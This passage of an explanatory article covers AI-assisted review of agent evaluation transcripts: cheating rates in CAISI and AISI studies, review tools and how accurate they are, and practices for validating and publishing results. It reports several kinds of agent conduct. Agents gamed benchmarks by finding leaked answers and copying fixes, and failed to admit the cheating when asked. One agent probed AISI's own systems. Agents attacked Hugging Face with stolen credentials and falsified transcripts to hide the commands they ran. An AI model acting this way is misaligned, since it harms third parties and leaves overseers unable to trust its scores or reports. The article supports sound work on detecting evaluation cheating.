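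On Cybench, agents found the flag or a walkthrough online in 0.3% of runs. On SWE-bench Verified, they looked up a newer version of the code in 0.1% of runs and passed the tests without a real fix in 0.2%. The highest rate NIST lists is 4.8%, on a private version of CVE-Bench, where agents must attack a server through a particular security hole. In one of those runs, GPT-4o sent the server endless random data until it stopped responding.

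These averages hide differences between models. CAISI found all five cases of getting past the SWE-bench tests in o4-mini's runs (1% of its 498 tasks) and none in the other four models' runs. CAISI also mentions a Cybench flag accidentally left in a configuration file. This sounds like the leak Transluce found in Chunky, but CAISI doesn't name the task.

Some of the agents that CAISI caught cheating hadn't broken any stated rule. Its Cybench prompt didn't forbid looking up walkthroughs, and its CVE-Bench prompt didn't say that agents had to use the specified security hole. These runs still count as cheating under CAISI's definition because their scores were inflated, but they are weak evidence of whether the models would disobey a clear instruction. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the center has since rewritten these prompts. It also decided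 to run coding tests offline and to limit internet access in hacking tests to software installation and a list of approved websites.

Failed attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. All 14 models in one CAISI analysis tried at least once to guess a Cybench flag, and none of the guesses worked. AISI counted attempts in a July 2026 study of newer models. An AI reviewer found them in 14.1% of GPT-5.4's runs, 12.6% of GPT-5.6 Sol's and 7.8% of Claude Mythos Preview's, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI treats these rates as lower bounds. They can't be compared with CAISI's percentages, which include only successful attempts.

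AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* describes one case in which AISI had set up a task incorrectly, making it impossible to solve. The agent responded by running code on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's own testing systems, and set off a security alert.

The study also asked the models whether they had done anything suspicious. They didn't reliably admit to cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating either. A reviewer therefore needs the record of what the agent did as well as the agent's own account.

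### Inspect Scout and Transect

AISI has since worked with the company Meridian Labs on Inspect Scout, an open-source tool for reviewing transcripts. It runs scanners, which are functions that take part of a transcript and return a result that can go in a table. Users can write their own scanners or use ready-made ones. AISI's *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout* lists ready-made scanners for refusals, for signs that a model has identified its task as a test, and for attempts to use tools that aren't available, which is the kind of problem Transluce found in InterCode.

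CAISI contributed ideas for Docent features based on its own work, according to its *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, and joined AISI and others in writing a guide to the method. CAISI's description of its earlier cheating detector doesn't mention Docent. Both tools use rubrics and direct people to specific passages, but anyone using a language model to review thousands of transcripts might arrive at that design independently.

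*Transect* (Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues, October 2026) presents a tool for following what happened in a single very long run. AISI and Meridian Labs built it on Inspect Scout. The user describes a family of tests once, including the kinds of activity to look for. Transect then divides each run into phases, labels them and lays them out on a timeline alongside recorded events. Each label links back to the transcript.

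| Tool | What the user provides | What the tool returns |
|---|---|---|
| Docent | A question, which becomes a rubric or an analysis plan | Matches with cited passages, and counts |
| CAISI's cheating detector | Known ways to cheat on each benchmark, and the intended solutions | An average confidence score from three models |
| Inspect Scout | Ready-made or custom scanners | A table of results |
| Transect | Activity labels for a family of tests | A timeline of each run, linked to the transcript |

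Pilditch and colleagues contrast Transect's reusable setup with Docent, which they describe as a tool for exploring transcripts interactively. They worry that analysts who can freely change the rubric, the reviewing model and the unit of analysis will reach findings nobody can reproduce. This contrast fits Docent's first version better than it fits Docent's analysis plans, because those plans also record each step. Docent's searches work well for finding a behavior across thousands of runs, while Transect helps a reader follow one run from beginning to end.

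Pilditch and colleagues demonstrate Transect on a run in which Claude Opus 4.7 had to carry out a machine-learning project and write a paper about it. The run produced 13 million tokens, which would take one person about 650 hours to read. Transect's timeline showed the agent spending most of its effort on practical operations and on writing the manuscript, with little sign of a sustained period of forming hypotheses. This is one run of one model, so it can't show how such agents usually do research. Claude delegated much of the work to 79 sub-agents, which produced 89% of the tokens. Transect's built-in labels for sub-agents describe what Claude asked them to do, so a reviewer has to check the transcript to see what they actually did.

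## How accurate is AI-assisted review, and how should evaluators use it?

When Transluce released Docent in March 2025, nobody had measured how often it was right. Meng and colleagues admitted that its summaries often contained false positives, and suggested building a benchmark of known issues in agent transcripts to test Docent and similar tools. Two sets of labeled transcripts now serve much the same purpose, but no published test of Docent has used either.

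Such tests rely on three measures. Sensitivity is the share of flawed transcripts that a reviewer catches. Specificity is the share of sound transcripts that it passes. Precision is the share of flagged transcripts that are actually flawed, and it depends on how common the flaw is as well as on the reviewer. The human check of GPT-5's matches for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard measured only precision.

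### Two sets of labeled transcripts

Jeff Mohl, Nelson Gardner-Challis and colleagues measured all three in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, published in July 2026. They tested scanners built with Inspect Scout, so their numbers don't apply directly to Docent. The scanners looked for four kinds of flaw: exposed answers, tool failures, guessable answers, and unclear answer formats, where a correct solution might fail because the task didn't specify units or decimal places.

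Five people graded transcripts from 0 (no evidence of a flaw) to 3 (a flaw that changed whether the run passed). A grade of 2 (a clear flaw with no apparent effect on the result) or higher counted as a flaw. The team refined the scanners using human grades for 770 transcripts, then froze them and compared their results with human grades for 742 more. The test transcripts came from new tasks in SWE-bench Verified and CORE-Bench and from three benchmarks the team hadn't used in development. Because flaws were rare, the graders read extra flagged transcripts, and the team weighted the results to correct for this.

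| Flaw | GPT-5.4: sensitivity / specificity / precision | Claude Sonnet 4.6: sensitivity / specificity / precision |
|---|---|---|
| Exposed answer | 0.70 / 0.84 / 0.39 | 0.42 / 0.95 / 0.62 |
| Tool failure | 0.74 / 0.89 / 0.16 | 0.17 / 0.92 / 0.12 |
| Guessable answer | 0.93 / 0.86 / 0.62 | 0.44 / 0.94 / 0.69 |
| Unclear answer format | 0.25 / 0.97 / 0.37 | 0.45 / 0.89 / 0.31 |

Sonnet 4.6 caught 17% of the tool failures and flagged 8% of the transcripts without one, which is little better than picking transcripts at random. Some of these figures are very uncertain. The graders confirmed only ten tool failures, so the 95% interval for GPT-5.4's sensitivity runs from 42% to 100%.

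The human grades may also be biased toward the scanners' answers, because graders could see what the scanners had reported on the test transcripts. If a grader and a scanner both missed a flaw, that would count as a correct pass, so the real sensitivity may be lower than measured. The team did little to optimize the scanners, though, and better ones are probably possible.

The scanners did find real flaws. In one CORE-Bench task, the agent was supposed to run three scripts and read two labels off the resulting graph, but it could find the labels in the plotting script without running anything. On SWE-bench Verified, Sonnet 4.6 came across the official fix in the project's version history and copied it, including the comments.

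The second set of labels is MALT, released in October 2025 by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities. It covers 10,919 transcripts from 403 software and research tasks. The labels mostly concern reward hacking and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming). When METR allowed false alarms on 5% of the good transcripts, the best AI reviewers caught 80 to 90% of the bad ones.

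These results are much better than those of Mohl and colleagues, but MALT's cases are probably easier. METR found its natural examples of reward hacking partly by searching for words such as "cheating" and "exploit" and by looking into odd scores, so MALT is probably missing hacks that left no such signs. METR found no natural sandbagging, so it told Claude 3.7 Sonnet to underperform, then had another model delete mentions of that instruction from the reasoning. METR warns that the prompted examples are often obvious.

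Another limitation for anyone reusing MALT is that people checked only 1,014 of its harmless transcripts. METR expects about 6% of the other 8,229 to be mislabeled. Because that is more than the 5% false-alarm rate it was trying to measure, METR reported accuracy only on the checked portion.

### From alarms to a flaw rate

Suppose 50 of 1,000 transcripts contain an exposed answer. With a sensitivity of 0.70, GPT-5.4 would catch 35 of them. It would also wrongly flag 152 of the other 950, or 16%. Only 35 of its 187 flags, about 19%, would be correct. Precision in the July study was higher, at 39%, because exposed answers were more common there (roughly 13% of transcripts, judging by the other figures). If a reviewer as good as the best ones on MALT checked the same 1,000 transcripts, just under half of its flags would be correct.

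Even 19% precision is useful to someone who plans to check the flagged transcripts. Reading all 187 would turn up 35 flaws, compared with about nine in 187 transcripts chosen at random.

The mistake would be to publish the alarm rate, 18.7%, as the flaw rate, which is 5%. If *p* is the true flaw rate, alarms come from the flawed transcripts that the reviewer catches and the sound ones that it gets wrong:

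alarm rate = sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*)

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (alarm rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example, this is (0.187 + 0.84 − 1) / (0.70 + 0.84 − 1) = 0.027 / 0.54, or 5%.

The correction is only as accurate as its inputs. The study's 95% interval for this specificity is 0.82 to 0.86, and over that range the same 187 alarms correspond to a flaw rate anywhere from 1.3% to 8.4%. Specificity also varies between benchmarks. On CVE-Bench, the scanners raised alarms about exposed answers in almost every transcript, so using a specificity measured elsewhere would give a badly wrong estimate.

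Checking the alarms by hand avoids this problem, because the number of confirmed flaws is a minimum for the number present. The number of unchecked alarms is a reliable minimum only if few of them are false. AISI reports its rates of attempted cheating as lower bounds. It revised its AI reviewer several times to reduce false alarms, and tested it on known cases of cheating to see how many it missed.

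An evaluator may also scan a benchmark and find no flaws. Suppose the reviewer has a sensitivity of 50%, and people check every alarm and dismiss them all. If 5% of transcripts were flawed, each scan would have had a 0.05 × 0.5 = 2.5% chance of exposing a flaw. The chance that *n* scans would expose none is 0.975^*n*, which drops below 5% at 119 scans, so Mohl and colleagues recommend about 120. A reviewer that caught every flaw would need 59 scans, and one with Sonnet 4.6's sensitivity to tool failures would need about 350.

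Ruling out rarer problems takes far more transcripts. CAISI found agents looking up answers in 0.3% of Cybench runs. Ruling out a rate that low with the same reviewer, which catches half of cases, would take about 2,000 transcripts with no problem flagged. This calculation holds only if the transcripts are independent. Ten runs on each of 12 tasks make 120 transcripts, but they provide no evidence about leaked answers in the benchmark's other tasks.

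### Why AI reviewers make mistakes

Many of the errors in the July study came from missing context. CORE-Bench deliberately leaves software uninstalled because setting it up is part of the task, but GPT-5.4 often reported this as a tool failure. On τ²-Bench, a simulated customer told the agent which order contained a tablet, and GPT-5.4 reported the order number as a leaked answer. Sonnet 4.6 interpreted both situations correctly with the same prompts.

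In other cases the rule was unclear. During one CVE-Bench run, Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a program using a secret key that it apparently remembered from training. The key is public, so this could be a leaked answer or ordinary expert knowledge. Both the human grader and the scanners gave it a 1. Human graders usually gave ambiguous cases like this a 1, while the scanners often scored them higher.

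AI reviewers also miss more problems in long transcripts. *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) cites Martin and Roger's finding that leading models missed subtly dangerous actions 2 to 30 times more often when 800,000 tokens of harmless activity came first.

An AI reviewer may also accept the agent's own account of what it did. In July 2026, agents in OpenAI's hacking tests used an unauthorized message board to organize an attack on the AI company Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) draws on about 1,300 very long transcripts, which the investigators analyzed mainly with GPT-5.6 Sol. They found that the model would often "uncritically adopt the perspective" of the agent. One agent had used stolen credentials to propose a malicious code change under an innocent-sounding description, and GPT-5.6 Sol's summary didn't make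 clear that this was deceptive. A second AI reviewer then suggested that the first had been too harsh, because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

GPT-5.6 Sol also left a large amount of data out of a draft chart and reported nonexistent differences between two datasets. Its reports ran to well over a thousand pages, too many for the investigators to check thoroughly. They believe a careful person with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no person could have read the transcripts in the six days the investigators spent at OpenAI. About 5% of the agents in the attack also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so the model was analyzing some of its own behavior. METR saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but couldn't rule it out.

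### A working procedure

*Seven Simple Steps for Log Analysis in AI Systems* (Dubois, Zorer et al., 2026), the guide that CAISI and AISI staff helped write, describes a procedure that guards against many of these errors. Evaluators first decide what they want to know, then gather the transcripts and the details of how the tests ran. They read some transcripts by hand and narrow the question to something a transcript can show. They write an AI reviewer only after this, and check it against human labels before using its results.

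For the reading stage, Dubois and colleagues recommend mixing random transcripts with ones likely to reveal problems: runs that hit a limit, successes that took suspiciously few steps, and cases where a model solved hard tasks but failed easy ones. They also suggest removing incomplete runs. But an evaluator looking for broken environments should probably keep them, since a crash may be evidence of one.

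The rubric should define each category and give examples of what does and doesn't belong in it. Evaluators should also give the reviewer any context the transcript lacks, such as the intended solution. This context might have prevented some of the mistakes on CORE-Bench. Dubois and colleagues advise asking the reviewer to explain its reasoning before giving a verdict and to cite the relevant passages, because AI reviewers sometimes report things that clearly aren't there. Evaluators should split long transcripts into pieces for the reviewer.

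Running two different models helps find unclear cases. Running the same model twice is less informative. Mohl and colleagues found that GPT-5.4 agreed with itself much more than with Sonnet 4.6, so a second run is likely to repeat any misunderstanding from the first.

To validate the AI reviewer, people should label a sample of transcripts without seeing its answers. The sample should include transcripts the reviewer did not flag, since that is the only way to find out what it missed. Several people should label anything that requires subjective judgment. If evaluators switch the reviewer to another model, they have to repeat the validation.

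Good agreement with human labels doesn't guarantee that the behavior was defined correctly. In Dubois and colleagues' worked example, a scanner sorted runs into four categories of refusal with 99% accuracy on 400 samples. While reviewing the results, the team noticed agents that gave up and claimed the task was unsolvable, and had to add this behavior to the definition of an indirect refusal. It is still an open question how large a validation sample should be and how quickly accuracy falls as transcripts get longer.

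Transluce advises users to ask for data instead of asking a model to confirm a hypothesis. For example, someone who suspects that a model spends less time exploring files before it starts coding should have an AI reviewer rate the exploration in each transcript separately, then compare the ratings themselves. Transluce also recommends asking only questions that the transcripts can answer, because a language model is more likely to make something up when the information isn't there.

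Some evidence favors comparing runs directly. *Hacking or Just Failing?* cites a test called TRACE, in which the best model detected 63% of reward hacks when it compared runs and 45% when it didn't. Evaluators can reconcile this with Transluce's advice by using comparisons to find suspicious runs and then judging each one separately.

### Objections to systematic review

Cost is less of an obstacle than it was. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used their tool BenchGuard to check 50 complex bioinformatics tasks for under $15. People's time is likely to cost more. Reading the full transcripts behind the 187 alarms in the earlier example would take about 47 hours at 5,000 tokens per transcript, though checking only the passages the reviewer cites might take three. Very long runs can still be expensive to review. METR estimates that the Hugging Face investigation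 used about $400,000 worth of model access, which OpenAI provided for free.

Some flaws are harder to catch because they leave no trace in a transcript. If the scoring code is wrong, the run may still look normal. A leaked answer doesn't show up unless an agent uses it. When Mohl and colleagues gave agents the solutions, many ignored them and tried to do the work themselves, sometimes failing. Evaluators therefore need to check the benchmark's files as well. They could also tell an agent to look for shortcuts, which would make leaks easier to see.

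Automated audits can do some of this checking. *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a tool, used on 168 benchmarks, that downloads a benchmark's files, examines each task, and records the evidence for each fault and its likely effect on scores. According to Mohl and colleagues, adding transcripts for some of the benchmarks revealed more major faults than the files alone. Transcripts had mixed results with BenchGuard. On ScienceAgentBench, full transcripts raised the share of known faults it found from 83.3% to 91.7% with one model. Those percentages match 10 and 11 out of 12, so the gain may be a single fault. On a second benchmark, which had only transcript summaries, the benefit was inconsistent.

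Agents can also falsify their transcripts. In the Hugging Face incident, some learned to make a transcript show a different command from the one they had run. METR found this in about 7% of the transcripts, and all the cases it found were small experiments and easy to spot. Keeping a log that agents can't access, as in the setup used for *Hacking or Just Failing?*, would make such changes much harder.

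People also disagree about what counts as a shortcut. CAISI asks whether a solution undermines what the task was meant to measure, while AISI asks whether the agent went outside the task's scope or broke an explicit rule. The choice can determine the result. METR (2026) tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model completes it half the time. Counting runs with cheating as failures gave 11.3 hours, and counting them as successes gave more than 270. Excluding them gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400, because several of the most informative long tasks were left without data. METR considers none of these estimates reliable. NIST wants evaluators to standardize how they find and prevent cheating, which would make results easier to compare, but a measurement this sensitive to the rule would still be unreliable.

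Finally, reviewing only failures, as Transluce did for its InterCode repairs, can make scores less accurate. Suppose an agent passes 60 of 100 tasks, five of them through shortcuts, and five of its 40 failures are on broken tasks. Removing only the broken tasks raises its score from 60% to 63%. Counting the shortcuts as failures too gives 55 out of 95, or 58%, so the partial correction moved the score in the wrong direction. Evaluators can avoid this by reviewing successes as carefully as failures and setting the rules for exclusion before they see the effect on the score. They should also rerun every model after a repair, because installing the programs that one model tried to use may help that model more than its competitors.

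### What to publish when a flaw turns up

An evaluator who finds a flaw should publish the original score, the corrected score, the rule for excluding or rescoring runs, and the affected transcripts. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol are a good example, because readers who disagree with its usual rule can see what result a different rule would give. If an AI reviewer found the flaw, the evaluator should also publish the rubric, the model used, the reviewer's measured sensitivity and specificity, and how many of its flags people checked.

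Publishing transcripts risks letting future models train on them and learn the answers. METR therefore released only the 7,179 MALT transcripts whose tasks were already public. For private tasks, an evaluator could publish the scores and the rule, and let an outside reviewer read the transcripts in confidence.
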